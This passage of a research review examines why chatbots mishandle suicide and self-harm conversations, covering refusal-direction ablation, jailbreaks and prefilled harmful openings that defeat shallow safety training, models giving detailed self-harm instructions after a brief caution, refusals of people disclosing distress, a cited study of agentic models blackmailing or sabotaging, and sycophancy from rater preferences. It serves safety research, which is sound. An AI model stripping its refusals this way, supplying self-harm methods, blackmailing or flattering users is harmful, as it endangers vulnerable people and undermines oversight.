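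Harmful replies were rare overall but concentrated in the self-harm category, where the rate was 17.5 per cent for Grok 4 Fast, 4.8 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, 2.9 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 1.9 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5 nano stayed below 1.2 per cent in every category. The researchers read the replies and found that all five models had trouble with indirect, ambiguous or information-seeking messages, which they tended to answer neutrally and accurately with little attention to risk. They did not report separate failure rates for direct and indirect messages, so the size of the difference is unknown.

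The same study complicates the hypothesis. GPT-4o mini sorted the messages and was also one of the five models that answered them. On a validation set, its labels agreed with those of human experts slightly better than the experts' labels agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.65 against 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement). So a model can identify a message as a sign of crisis when prompted to, yet answer the same kind of message badly, perhaps because it doesn't use that ability unprompted.

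Mpathic's tests, released in May 2026, also give mixed evidence. Its clinicians scored detection, interpretation and response quality. GeekWire reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when suicide risk was obvious and worse on subtle early signs, as the hypothesis predicts. All the models did worse on eating disorders, where users often present the danger as dieting or discipline. Yet mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that models "often recognized signs of distress" even when users didn't state the risk directly, but that their replies fell short. Mpathic sells its services to some of the developers whose models it ranks, and a finding that models need more clinical input suits its business. However, using clinicians as graders avoids some of the problems with model judges.

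### Telling the model what it missed

If missed cues cause bad replies, supplying the missing information should improve them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, using eight older models and 1,308 generated messages that hinted at suicidal thoughts. In one condition, they used the system prompt to tell the model that the person had been expressing existential concerns and that it should respond carefully. The rate of harmful replies fell in seven of the eight models, from 20 to 11 per cent in a small Llama model and from 8 to 2 per cent in GPT-4o mini. But the share of replies judged suitable fell in six of them. The instruction to respond carefully, rather than the added information, could also have caused some of the reduction in harmful replies.

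Goel and colleagues separated the two. They gave eight models posts from people disclosing suicidal thoughts or self-harm, sometimes with labels describing what the post expressed. On the Reddit posts, the labels did not significantly reduce risky replies in any model and increased them in four. GPT-4o mini's rate of risky replies rose from 39 to 57 per cent. A response protocol written with clinicians, given without the labels, reduced risk in 22 of 24 comparisons across models and datasets.

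These results are compatible. Li's messages only hinted at suicidal thoughts, so a warning could add information, while many of Goel's Reddit posts came from people who had already said what was wrong. Recognition seems to matter most where the signs are indirect, and where the danger is plain, models still need to be able to respond to it appropriately.

Models can recognise a user's distress when asked about it and still fail to direct the user to help. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated pairs of conversations in which a user's distress grew to include thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. In one conversation of each pair, the user also held a delusional belief. When asked to rate the user's distress in the last four turns, models rated it as moderate in 88 to 99 per cent of the delusional turns, almost as often as in the others. But OLMo-3-7B directed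 the user to help in only 22 per cent of the delusional conversations, compared with 66 per cent of the others. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not show this drop.

Making four weaker models assess distress before each reply multiplied their odds of enabling harm by 0.36 when there was no delusion. With a delusion, it multiplied the odds by about 0.97 (0.36 × 2.69), which is essentially no improvement.

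Models also seem able to distinguish good replies from bad ones. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, had three chatbots rate clinicians' replies to 24 remarks by hypothetical patients, on a scale from −3 to +3. The ratings correlated with those of expert suicidologists at 0.93 for ChatGPT-4o, 0.96 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.81 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three were too lenient, by 0.6 to 0.9 points on average, but Claude scored better overall than several groups of trained professionals. The researchers point out that judging a reply is different from giving one. The test also leaves out the hard part of recognition, since a model asked to grade replies to a suicidal patient doesn't have to detect that the patient is at risk.

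### Replies that name the risk and still supply the content

Missed cues can explain why models do worse when distress is indirect, and why they so often respond to a task request or a factual question with an ordinary answer. They explain harmful replies that mention the danger much less well. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that harmful replies from Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Scout typically opened with a brief caution or a suggestion to seek help, then went straight to detailed instructions.

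A defender of the hypothesis could say that certain words may trigger a stock warning without the model inferring anything about this user, much as the probes reacted to advocacy posts. That could explain some of these replies. But a model that has registered a request as dangerous enough for a warning already has reason to withhold the details, whoever is asking.

The reflex account also fails when the user has said outright that they are at risk. GeekWire describes a test by Mpathic in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts and the model replied with reassurance and detailed dangerous information. Either the model did not detect an explicit statement of risk, which is hard to reconcile with how well models label such statements when asked, or it detected the danger and something else determined the reply. The second possibility has some support from research suggesting that models represent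 the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

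## Recognising danger without acting on it

According to the second hypothesis, detecting danger, deciding whether to refuse and composing a good reply are separate computations, so a model can get the first right and the others wrong. It might recognise that a request is dangerous and answer it anyway, or recognise that someone is suicidal and either end the conversation or continue it badly. Better detection alone would not fix these failures.

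Two lines of research are relevant, but neither focuses on requests for dangerous information in self-harm contexts. Most work on what happens inside a model when it refuses uses generic harmful requests unrelated to self-harm. The most detailed study of how models internally process self-harm looks at disclosures, in which nobody asks for dangerous information.

### A direction for refusing

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Chat software inserts a few tokens (short pieces of text) between the user's message and the reply, and the researchers recorded the activations there, just before the model starts to write. For each layer and token position, they computed a difference of means:

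r = μ − ν

Here μ is the average activation over the harmful instructions and ν is the average over the harmless ones. This gave many candidate directions. The researchers tested them on a separate set of instructions and kept the one that did most to stop refusals when removed and to cause them when added.

Ablation works as in the earlier two-number example. With r̂ for r scaled to length one, each activation x becomes

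x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

They did this at every layer and every token so that later layers could not put the direction back. They steered the model by adding r itself at one layer.

Suppose that activations have only three numbers, and that they average (2, 3, 4) for harmful instructions and (1, 1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r = (1, 2, 2), which has length 3, and r̂ = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). A new message with the activation x = (6, 3, 3) has the projection

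r̂ · x = (6 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 6

This is above the harmful average of about 5.3, so the model would probably refuse. Ablation gives

x′ = (6, 3, 3) − 6 × (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) = (4, −1, −1)

whose projection is zero. Steering works in the opposite direction: adding r to the harmless average (1, 1, 2) gives (2, 3, 4), exactly the harmful average.

In the real models, ablation sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful instructions, and steering made the models refuse harmless ones. One steered model refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

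The idea that a single direction controls refusal now looks like a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that call for different kinds of refusal, including unsafe requests, requests with missing information and requests for things a model can't do. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet steering along any of the directions increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused.

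Ablating the safety direction was more selective. It nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the prompts in the non-safety sets. A chatbot can respond to a disclosure by saying it isn't qualified to help, and that kind of refusal may not depend on the direction that Arditi and colleagues found.

### Harmfulness apart from refusal

Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful instructions and accept nearly all harmless ones, so the two groups differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model is about to refuse. A direction found by taking the difference of means between the groups could therefore represent either harmfulness or refusal.

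Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished recognising harm from refusing by studying harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the model's activations on these exceptions with its activations on other instructions at two points in the text. At the last token of the user's instruction, accepted harmful instructions resembled other harmful instructions. At the last token before the reply, they resembled other accepted instructions. Refused harmless instructions resembled other harmless instructions at the first point and other refused instructions at the second. The activations at the first point seem to encode whether the request is harmful, and those at the second whether the model will refuse it.

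Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make it refuse, so the researchers needed another test to tell the two apart. They appended a question asking whether the user's prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". When the instruction was harmless, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same steering makes a model refuse an ordinary request.

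A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional label, and that the direction may only bring out words associated with refusing. If so, a model that lacks the refusal signal may just not have started its reply with the words that usually lead into a refusal, without having weighed the request and decided to help.

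Zhao and colleagues reported a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. The toy example can illustrate this separation with a harmfulness direction ĥ = (2/3, −2/3, 1/3), which is perpendicular to r̂. The original activation (6, 3, 3) has a harmfulness projection of (12 − 6 + 3) / 3 = 3. Ablation reduces the refusal projection from 6 to 0, but the resulting activation (4, −1, −1) still has a harmfulness projection of (8 + 2 − 1) / 3 = 3. If the similarity between the directions were 0.1, ablation would also remove 0.1 × 6 from the harmfulness projection, leaving 2.4. The second hypothesis describes this kind of state, in which the harmfulness projection remains high and the refusal projection is zero.

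Models can reach a similar state without ablation. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Further training that taught models to accept harmful instructions also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. Their detector, which used this signal in a Qwen2 model, correctly classified 75 per cent of persuasion-based jailbreak prompts, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

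There are reasons to be cautious about the harmfulness direction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, readings along such a direction mostly reflected which token ended the instruction. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions are more consistent, so results for generic harm may not carry over to self-harm. The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the two were closely aligned around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers.

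A model's representations of harm and refusal can be separate and still influence each other. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for this influence in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some latents mattered for refusal across all seven categories of harm they tested. Others were specific to particular categories and seemed to encode the harmful subject. Suppressing these harm latents also suppressed the refusal latents, at a rate of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for random latents. The probability that the reply opened with "I", as in "I cannot", fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama.

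So recognising harm normally helps to trigger refusal, at least in these two small models. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which only requires the connection to fail sometimes. The connection is not strong enough to rule out such failures.

### Refusing people who disclose

Goel and colleagues compared labels with a clinicians' protocol and measured how often models refused to engage with a disclosure. They gave eight models 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 from SH-Detection and 243 from X-Sensitive. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gpt-oss-20b, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, MedGemma-1.5-4B and Phi-4-mini.

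The design was two by two: every model answered every post with neither the labels nor the protocol, with each alone, and with both.

The protocol divides posts into crisis, elevated and standard levels of concern. A reply at the crisis level should express concern plainly, validate the person's distress, point them to emergency services and a crisis line, encourage them to contact someone they trust, and ask whether they are safe. It should stay under about 150 words and leave out general advice. When a model received the protocol without labels, it had to choose the level itself.

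One model judge sorted the replies into the five groups described earlier. The refusal figures below combine explicit refusal, deferral and generic non-engagement. A second judge checked each reply against 29 yes-or-no items covering inattention, bias and stigma, inaccurate information, uncritical affirmation and overconfidence. A reply counted as risky if any item was positive.

The table shows what percentage of replies to Reddit posts were refusals and what percentage the judge flagged, for the two models that refused most and for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

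| Condition | Phi-4-mini: refused | flagged | Llama-3.1-8B: refused | flagged | Gemini 3.8 Flash: refused | flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 21.5 | 49.3 | 12.9 | 55.5 | 0.4 | 17.8 |
| Labels | 18.6 | 59.4 | 1.2 | 71.8 | 0.6 | 18.6 |
| Protocol | 10.7 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Both | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

Refusing to respond to disclosures was mostly a problem in Phi and Llama. GPT-4o mini refused 3 to 7 per cent of posts depending on the dataset, and the other five models rarely refused any. Risky replies were much more widespread.

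Llama's results with labels show most clearly that refusal and risk can move in opposite directions. Its refusals almost disappeared, while its flagged replies rose from 55.5 to 71.8 per cent. Labels sometimes reduced one fault but increased another. For Gemma-3-27B on X-Sensitive posts, inattention fell from 11.9 to 6.2 per cent, but inaccurate information, including irrelevant support resources and inappropriate advice to escalate, rose from 13.6 to 63.2 per cent. The prompt may have contributed by telling models not to mention the labels, which could lead a cautious model to avoid naming the risk.

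The protocol reduced both refusal and risk, although part of the improvement may come from the match between its instructions and the scoring. The protocol tells the model to acknowledge danger and point to support, and the judge penalises replies that don't respond to danger. Short replies also have less room for inaccurate or overconfident claims. Even so, the model must already have been capable of writing much better replies, because it wrote them once it was told how.

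Recognition still made a difference in one case. On X-Sensitive posts, the protocol alone barely changed Gemini's rate of flagged replies, from 16.9 to 16.5 per cent. Adding the labels, which assigned those posts to the elevated level, reduced the rate to 2.1 per cent. Gemini may have been assigning the posts too low a level without the labels.

### Removing the refusal direction

The same researchers then examined the internals of six of the models. They built a refusal direction from 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, after removing any that mentioned suicide or self-harm. If models treat disclosures as a separate category from harmful instructions, this direction should have little to do with whether they refuse disclosures.

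The direction predicted explicit refusals well in Phi and Llama. Its AUC for separating them from engaged replies was 0.73 to 0.90 for Phi, depending on the dataset, and 0.88 to 0.93 for Llama. Most of the other models refused too few posts for a reliable estimate. In gpt-oss-20b, however, the direction did no better than chance on SH-Detection posts (AUC 0.49), although that figure is based on only 20 refusals.

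Goel and colleagues ablated the direction in Phi and Llama to test whether it also causes refusals. They tested each model on all the posts it had refused and an equal number it had engaged with. The table gives the results for Reddit posts, in percentages. "Named risk" means that the reply explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, and g is a smaller shift that the next paragraphs explain.

| Condition | Phi: refused | named risk | flagged | Llama: refused | named risk | flagged |
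|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 35.3 | 49.8 | 44.7 | 34.0 | 73.7 | 48.2 |
| Refusal direction ablated | 18.6 | 38.4 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 52.6 | 71.9 |
| Random direction ablated | 31.4 | 51.9 | 47.8 | 30.9 | 74.5 | 46.4 |
| g subtracted | 15.2 | 50.0 | 57.4 | 14.9 | 61.6 | 57.5 |
| Protocol and labels | 1.7 | 100.0 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 2.8 |
| Protocol and labels, g added back | 10.5 | 99.8 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 2.1 |

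Each model had originally refused half of these posts, but it refused only about a third when it generated new replies with no internal changes (first row). At least 29 per cent of the posts that Phi had refused therefore got an engaged reply the second time.

Ablating the direction reduced refusals much more than ablating a random one, so the direction helps cause them. A model may therefore refuse someone in distress through some of the same mechanisms it uses to refuse a request for help with a crime. This doesn't show that the model misclassifies a disclosure of distress as a harmful request, because the two could activate those mechanisms through different earlier computations.

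Ablation cut Phi's explicit refusals from 19.7 to 0.5 per cent, but softer forms of withdrawal, such as handing the person off to someone else, went from about 16 to 18 per cent. These softer forms seem to depend on something other than what was ablated, much as the non-safety refusals did for Joad and colleagues. In Llama, ablation removed nearly all refusals of every kind.

Once the refusals had gone, the share of replies that the judge flagged rose from 44.7 to 71.4 per cent in Phi and from 48.2 to 71.9 per cent in Llama. The researchers treated these percentages as descriptive and instead tested the average number of flags per reply, which rose from 0.74 to 1.28 in Phi and from 0.88 to 1.23 in Llama. The flagged share rose in five of the six combinations of model and dataset and stayed at 21.7 per cent for Llama on X-Sensitive. Some of the increase may simply reflect longer replies with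 more to criticise.

The fall in named risk is harder to reconcile with a clean separation between recognition and refusal. If the direction only controlled refusal, removing it should have left the model just as likely to mention suicide or self-harm. The direction may also carry some information about danger, since it comes from the same ambiguous contrast that Zhao and colleagues set out to untangle. Or the refusals may often have named the risk, while the replies that replaced them did not.

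### Reversing the effect of the guidance

If the protocol reduces refusals by weakening the refusal signal, then changing that signal directly inside the model should reproduce or reverse the effect. Goel and colleagues measured how much the protocol lowered the projection on the refusal direction for the same posts, and called the average drop g. Subtracting g when the protocol is absent should then reduce refusals, and adding g when it is present should restore them.

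Both predictions held in Phi. On Reddit posts, subtracting g cut refusals from 35.3 to 15.2 per cent, and adding it back under the protocol raised them from 1.7 to 10.5 per cent, restoring about a quarter of the refusals that the protocol had removed. Random shifts of the same size had neither effect. On SH-Detection, adding g back raised refusals to 47.0 per cent, above the unmodified model's 37.4 per cent. When the team repeated the Reddit test at another layer, selected without any self-harm data, most of the effects held, but a random subtraction also lowered refusals.

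In Llama, subtracting g cut refusals to 14.9 per cent, but adding it back had no effect. The researchers suggest that the protocol also changes other things in Llama that keep refusals down. The controls partly support this. A random shift cut Llama's explicit refusals from 18.6 to 7.7 per cent, almost as much as subtracting g did (to 6.2 per cent), though it had little effect on refusals overall.

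The reversal may also have failed in Llama because the shift was too weak. On Reddit posts, g was 7.72 in Phi and 1.36 in Llama. Activations have different scales in different models, so these values are not directly comparable, but a separate test also suggests that Llama needed a larger shift. With the protocol in place, the researchers added fractions of the full direction r. Adding half of r made Phi refuse 44.5 per cent of posts and Llama only 0.5 per cent. Adding three-quarters raised these rates to 94.5 and 23.0 per cent, although most of Phi's output was then garbled. The direction can therefore still make Llama refuse while it is following the protocol, but this takes a much larger fraction of r than in Phi. The failed reversal is thus only weak evidence that Llama works differently.

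Restoring refusals in Phi did not bring back the risky replies. With refusals restored, the judge flagged 3.7 per cent of Phi's replies, compared with 44.7 per cent before the protocol. The protocol must therefore improve replies in some way other than reducing refusal. This is the study's best evidence that composing a good reply is a separate problem from deciding whether to give one.

To explore what that route might involve, Goel and colleagues also used attribution graphs, which estimate how much different internal features contributed to particular words. They examined 20 inattentive replies from three even smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, features for hedging and disclaimers appeared in five of six replies, alongside features for distress and danger. Llama-3.2-1B's graphs centred on forum formatting, first-person disclosure and apology. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, suicide-risk features were connected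 to features for crisis resources, but only weakly to the supportive-letter template that shaped the reply.

These patterns suggest that a model can represent the risk and still respond with a stock form of sympathy. But the graphs are descriptive, and without good replies for comparison, it is unclear whether the stock forms are the problem. The Qwen graph is the least certain because the researchers had to compute it with a different Qwen model, whose top prediction matched the word they were explaining in only 38 of 70 cases.

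None of this measures specific harmful advice directly. Each post is a single disclosure, with no request for dangerous information and no earlier conversation. A reply may have been flagged for missing distress or recommending an irrelevant service, without containing anything dangerous. Inattention accounts for most of the flags in the unmodified models. Uncritical affirmation, the category closest to encouragement, appeared in at most 4.4 per cent of any model's replies to Reddit posts. The causal tests cover two small models, neither of which is close to the systems most people now use.

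### Acknowledging risk while pulling away

A model can also become more explicit about danger and less likely to invite further discussion of it as a conversation goes on. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, recruited 43 therapists and trainees to test OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The clinicians played five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one per message and in a different random order. The clinicians put each disclosure into their own words and marked whether the reply recognised the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the person to seek support, named a specific resource and invited them to keep talking.

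Across 829 replies, the model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek help. It named a specific resource in 41 per cent of replies and invited further discussion in only 14 per cent. Those invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When the latest message disclosed past self-injury without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5 per cent on the first turn to 0.8 per cent on the seventh.

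Meanwhile, the odds of the model explicitly acknowledging risk rose by 62 per cent roughly every two turns, or about fourfold between the first and last messages. Failure to notice the danger can't easily explain this pattern, since acknowledgment and withdrawal increased together.

Every message added a risk factor, so the study can't separate the effect of more signs of risk from the effect of a longer conversation. The model might also stop inviting discussion in a long conversation about a harmless topic such as gardening. Each clinician graded the replies to their own messages, with no second grader. The study tested one model from 2025 and five of the 5,040 possible message orders.

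*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, found that users experienced refusals as part of a longer search for help, and that refusals affected how they understood their own needs and their access to care. It also points out that current designs offer little guidance on what should happen when a user pushes back.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) draws on crisis-intervention methods to specify a four-part reply to dangerous requests: a clear but supportive refusal, a brief step to calm the situation or help the person cope, a referral, and a short supportive closing. A model that learns only when to refuse has learned only the first part. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) lists a case in which a model recognised a patient's passive suicidal thoughts and gave a hotline number, but did not work on a safety plan or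 assess the risk systematically before starting treatment.

### Detecting harm and writing it anyway

The failure most relevant to specific harmful advice is when a model detects danger but supplies the content anyway. Chua and colleagues found signs of this while testing jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Sometimes the model's activations showed little sign of harm while it read the prompt, but a harmfulness signal appeared once it began writing the harmful reply, in some cases along with a refusal signal. The model kept writing, and the researchers think the signals came too late to change the reply.

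If the same thing happens in self-harm contexts, it could explain why a model adds a warning or a hotline number after dangerous content. It doesn't explain the replies that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues described, where the caution came before the detailed instructions.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, sometimes identify the danger in those steps and then give harmful advice anyway. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes failures in which the written reasoning identifies a request as highly risky and makes no excuse for the user's motive, yet the model still gives the harmful answer with a disclaimer. The paper treats these separately from cases where the reasoning never mentions a risk. When the reasoning does identify the risk, it is hard to argue that the model failed to detect it, although written reasoning is an imperfect record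 of what a model computes.

A reply that warns about a danger but still includes the dangerous content may be a compromise between two trained habits, warning people about danger and giving them what they asked for. Whether a model includes both or gives the warning instead of the dangerous content depends largely on which replies its training rewarded.

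## What safety training rewards and what it leaves in place

Safety training could leave a model that warns about a danger but still supplies the dangerous content, for several reasons. The training may change the model's behaviour without removing the information the model has learned. Its examples may not resemble real conversations. It may reward agreeing with users and completing tasks, and its effects may weaken when the developer later trains the model on something else. All of these could contribute to a single bad reply.

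### Knowledge that stays in the model

In safety training, a developer rewards some replies to a dangerous request more than others. This changes when a model uses what it learned in pretraining but does not delete that knowledge.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly alters the first few tokens of a reply. They call this shallow safety alignment. When they gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models, Llama 2 7B began 96.1 per cent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable".

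The researchers then gave the same instructions to the base versions of these models, which had no safety training. This time, the researchers wrote the first words of each reply. The table shows the percentage of replies that were harmful.

| Opening words supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
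| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

In ordinary text, people who say they can't do something rarely go on to do it, and a base model has learned this pattern. So a model can score well in safety training just by becoming more likely to start its response by saying it can't help.

To check whether real safety training works this way, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base version token by token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

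D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

Suppose that the chat model has a 95 per cent chance of starting with a refusal, while the base model has a 10 per cent chance. The divergence at the first token is

0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.90) ≈ 2.0

Now suppose both models are ten tokens into a harmful answer, and the chance of abandoning it is 5 per cent for the chat model and 4 per cent for the base model. The divergence is only about 0.001, so the two models behave almost identically at that point, even though the chat model has had safety training. Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama and Gemma, with a much larger divergence over the first few tokens than later.

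"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" suggests two reasons why safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. First, people who write example replies almost never write one that begins to give dangerous instructions and then breaks off. Second, reinforcement learning only rewards or penalises replies that the model itself produces. If one reply in a thousand opens with something other than a refusal, a run that samples 10,000 replies to dangerous requests has only about ten chances to penalise a harmful continuation.

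Shallow safety training makes a model's behaviour depend heavily on how its reply begins. When researchers started chat models' replies with part of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to more than 50 per cent. Such an opening can also occur by chance, so shallow training could help explain why the same model refuses a question on one attempt and answers it on the next.

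It is less clear whether this explanation covers replies that open with concern and then supply the content. In ordinary text, an answer rarely follows a refusal, but almost anything can follow an expression of sympathy. A model might learn to open warmly, which raters like, and then continue much as it would have without safety training. The table offers weak evidence for this. An apology alone left about 14 per cent of replies harmful in both models, while an apology followed by an explicit refusal left 1 to 2 per cent. But in Llama, "I cannot" alone worked no better than the apology, so the length of the opening may matter as much as its meaning. Qi and colleagues also studied refusals of harmful instructions, not replies to people in distress. A direct test would start a model's replies with an expression of concern and measure how often dangerous content follows.

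Safety training also appears to have some effect beyond the opening of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harm become easier to read from a model's activations as it gets further into a harmful reply. The signal was much weaker at the tokens of the reply itself, so the researchers had to insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there. A model may therefore carry information that its reply has become harmful but make little use of it when choosing the next word. This is consistent with Chua and colleagues' finding that harm signals can appear too late to change a reply.

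Safety training can be made less shallow. Qi and colleagues made models harder to exploit by training them on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, but its method has the model write an assessment and a decision before it replies. With this method, the effect of training spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision. Many current chatbots also reason before they answer, so measurements on Llama 2 and the first Gemma models may not describe them well.

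A model needs retained knowledge to supply dangerous information, but having that knowledge does little to explain why it does so. Models that almost never fail have the knowledge too, and it doesn't explain why a model would encourage self-harm. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method for isolating dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses, in modules that a developer can switch off. Like filtering the pretraining data, this method suits specialised subjects better than self-harm.

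### Examples that don't cover the conversation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes two ways safety training can fail. The first, competing objectives, occurs when a model trained both to follow instructions and to be safe receives a request for which it can't do both. The second, mismatched generalisation, occurs because pretraining makes the model capable in many more situations than safety training covers, so it can be capable in some where it has not learned to be careful.

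The conditions that allow deliberate attacks to succeed can also arise in ordinary conversations. A request for help with a farewell note creates a conflict between following instructions and protecting the user. A model can easily interpret a despairing remark in the middle of homework help, but the developer may never have included anything like it in safety training.

A model could perform perfectly on its training examples and still give harmful advice. If every example about suicide is a direct request in a first message, the model could learn to withhold information when someone openly asks for something dangerous, or it could learn to withhold information that might help a person at risk hurt themselves. Both rules produce the same replies on every example, so both earn the same reward. But if someone discloses distress and an hour later asks an ordinary-sounding question whose answer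 could help them hurt themselves, a model that learned the first rule would answer it.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models*, looked for harmful replies to prompts with no bad intent behind them. They tested 16 models and found such replies in every kind of model. They grouped the replies into two patterns, answers that say too much and speculative advice, and they attribute both to imperfect generalisation. The first pattern could plausibly lead to specific harmful advice, since someone who asks a narrow factual question could get dangerous detail that they never requested. They built a benchmark of 650 prompts across eight categories of risk, and used an automated search to find prompts that elicited these problems, so their results don't show how often ordinary users meet them.

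The best experimental evidence on the coverage of safety training comes from a different kind of failure. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which a model acting as an agent could blackmail someone or sabotage work to reach its goal. They concluded that Claude 4 misbehaved mainly because of gaps in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without the software tools an agent uses. They think that when safety training had not covered a situation, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect.

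The researchers first tried to reduce misaligned actions by training Claude Sonnet 4 on roughly 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and showed the assistant behaving well. The rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the assistant explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set brought it to about 1 per cent. The researchers got the same improvement from a dataset one twenty-eighth as large, in which Claude gave users thoughtful advice about their own dilemmas. Adding tool definitions to existing safety exercises also helped, even though the exercises didn't require the tools.

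A good score on the test did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, where it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Narrow training could also explain why GPT-5.1 did much better on one published set of dangerous requests than on another, although the second set may have been harder.

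In the December *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He begins with the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inside of models, and reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a notable admission from a developer about its own models, but it is a general judgement, not the result of a test of self-harm conversations.

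In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), researchers at Anthropic had AI agents devise training methods for ten failures, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. So training can generalise when researchers have a good measure of the failure. Developers have reasonable measures for direct requests about self-harm, but benchmarks for disclosures and fiction are much harder to build because clinicians disagree about the right reply to many of them.

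A deeper problem with narrow coverage as an explanation is that it fits almost any harmful reply, because one can always say afterward that the training examples must not have included a conversation like that one. To test the explanation, researchers would need to know what the examples were and predict failures from the gaps. Developers publish very little about their training examples, so outsiders can mostly show that models fail more often on unusual conversations, which may also be harder for other reasons.

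### Rewards for agreement and for finishing the task

Coverage would matter less if developers could always reward the right thing. But reward models learn from people, who tend to prefer replies that agree with them. A standard formula for reward models relates the probability that a rater prefers reply A over reply B to the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

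Suppose that raters choose an agreeable reply over a gently challenging one 60 per cent of the time. The difference in reward is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. In the idealised version of preference tuning, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.41/β), where β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting behaviour. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 58, so a model that began by agreeing half the time would end up agreeing about 98 per cent of the time. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, but a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

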